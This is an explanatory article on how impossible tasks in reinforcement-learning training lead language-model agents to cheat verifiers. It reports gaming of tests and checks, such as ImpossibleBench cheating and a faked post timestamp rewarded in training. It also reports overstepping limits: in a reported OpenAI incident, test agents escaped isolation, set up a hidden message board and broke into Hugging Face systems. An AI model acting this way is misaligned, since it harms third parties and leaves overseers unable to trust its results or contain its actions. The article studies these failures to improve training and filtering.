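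Nine models then attempted the altered tasks, with instructions to judge first whether each task was feasible and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. The share of cases in which they carried on anyway ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with long chains of dependent steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on 99.1% of the time.

Being good at completing tasks did not guarantee that a model would recognise impossible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 59.6% of the original tasks, the highest share, compared with 51.1% for GPT-5.5. But it carried on with 54.6% of the impossible ones. A low rate of carrying on doesn't prove good judgment, because a model that stopped on every task, even the solvable ones, would have a rate of zero.

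Dividing the work between a model that plans and one that executes lowered the average rate of carrying on with impossible tasks from 54.6% to 17.5%. Turning on the models' reasoning mode also helped, which seems to contradict the finding that longer reasoning leads to fewer refusals. The results may differ because a model can compare the steps of a task with a list of tools and notice a gap, while thinking longer about a forgotten fact mostly produces more candidate answers.

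Some models gave the correct answer without the necessary tool, which Cheng and colleagues took as a sign that the models had seen the data before. A verifier that checks only the answer would pass these rollouts and count the task as solvable.

The study compares finished models trained in many different ways, so it cannot show that training on solvable tasks caused the problem. It does show that explicitly telling a model to check feasibility is often not enough.

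### Impossible tasks that pass a filter

A single false pass can get an impossible task through a feasibility filter, so the tasks that are easiest to cheat on are the most likely to get through. The filter tends to remove the impossible tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, but these are harmless under GRPO because the model would have learned nothing from them.

Training on the impossible tasks that remain after filtering can reinforce cheating. If one rollout in eight passes by cheating and the other seven fail, the cheating rollout has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. Training then makes cheating more likely and correctly reporting the task as impossible less likely. As cheating spreads, the measured pass rate rises, so a method that selects tasks by their improvement in a trial run would rate the task as highly learnable.

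*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how readily models take such shortcuts. It pairs software tasks from two existing collections with tests that conflict with the written specification. A model can pass only by violating the specification, which counts as cheating because the instructions say to follow it. Leading models of the time cheated often on tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve many files, and less often on self-contained programming problems. In one comparison, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. If a model cheated that often on a single task, the task would fall within many difficulty bands and look fairly easy.

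Reflection used several defences against cheating while training Beam. During filtering, it gave an agent a catalogue of known cheats and had the agent try to earn full marks on each terminal task with an inadequate solution. It removed every task on which the agent succeeded. During training on software and terminal tasks, a judge model examined the final code of rollouts that had passed the verifier. If the judge found cheating, the rollout received no more reward than a failed attempt of the same length. Reflection updated the judge's instructions as the model discovered new cheats, and also removed tasks that had led to them.

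The adversarial agent can expose a weak verifier before training, but only through cheats that the agent can find, and removing the task discards a sound problem if the verifier was its only fault. The judge can respond to new cheats, but it was given only the final code, so it could miss a rollout that copied a correct fix from a source that was off limits. Neither measure rewards a model for stopping. On an impossible task, an honest report gets the same reward as a cheat the judge has caught, apart from a length penalty.

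### What happened when agents met impossible tasks

The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that impossible questions can lead to hacking during evaluation. It cites *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), in which researchers at two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During internal tests of cybersecurity skills, agents that should have been isolated from each other found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

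Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks. Each task asked the agent to break into a program through a specified weakness. The benchmark's developers had included impossible tasks unintentionally, because they could not always tell whether the weakness allowed a break-in.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board, so a never-solved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Some of the 198 may have been very hard rather than impossible. The agents also had unusually large amounts of computation for reasoning, and those that used more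 of it were more likely to join the message board.

This evidence supports Reflection's warning about evaluation, but it does not show that removing impossible tasks from training would have prevented the behavior. A model trained without impossible tasks might have been just as unlikely to give up.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* provides more direct evidence about training. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent discovered that it had far more control over its computer than anyone had intended, used that control to change the time, and received a positive reward. The task was impossible and the success was false, but a filter that looked only for a pass would have kept the task. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs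 behind the model mainly responsible for the incident. The increase is consistent with the rewards reinforcing the probing, though a trend in one run can't rule out other causes.

Newer models also seem more persistent. OpenAI notes in an account of its models for long-running work that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction in their environment. A newer model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way around the restriction.

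### Removing impossible tasks or labelling them

Removing impossible tasks from training keeps the model from being rewarded for false solutions, but including them can teach it to stop when a task can't be solved. Developers have to choose between these benefits only when they don't know which tasks are impossible. On an unlabelled impossible task, the model gets no reward for stopping but can get one for cheating, so developers have good reason to remove it. If the task is reliably labelled, the verifier can reward the model for stopping and give nothing for an apparent success.

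The labels will contain errors. In the set that Shi and colleagues checked, 13% of the rewritten problems were not properly unanswerable. If rewritten problems make up 10% of the training data, training might penalize a correct answer and reward a refusal on up to 1.3% of all problems.

Rewarding models for stopping also gives them a new way to cheat, because they can avoid hard tasks by calling them impossible. Pairs of tasks that make the same request with and without a necessary tool would make this harder, and the method of Cheng and colleagues produces such pairs. Suppose a tenth of the training tasks lack their tool, and the model can complete 60% of the others. It earns 1 for completing a task or for stopping when the tool is missing, and 0 otherwise. A model that always stops earns 0.10 on average, one that always tries earns 0.54, and one that tells the two kinds of task apart earns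 0.64. The verifier could also require the model to name the missing tool, so that a vague claim of impossibility would not pass.

Even a careful filter cannot keep every impossible task out of a large training run. OpenAI attributes part of its difficulty with this to unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors, which can make a sound task impossible when the model attempts it. Training therefore needs to give models some reward for reporting such failures. Since the incident, OpenAI has expanded its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.
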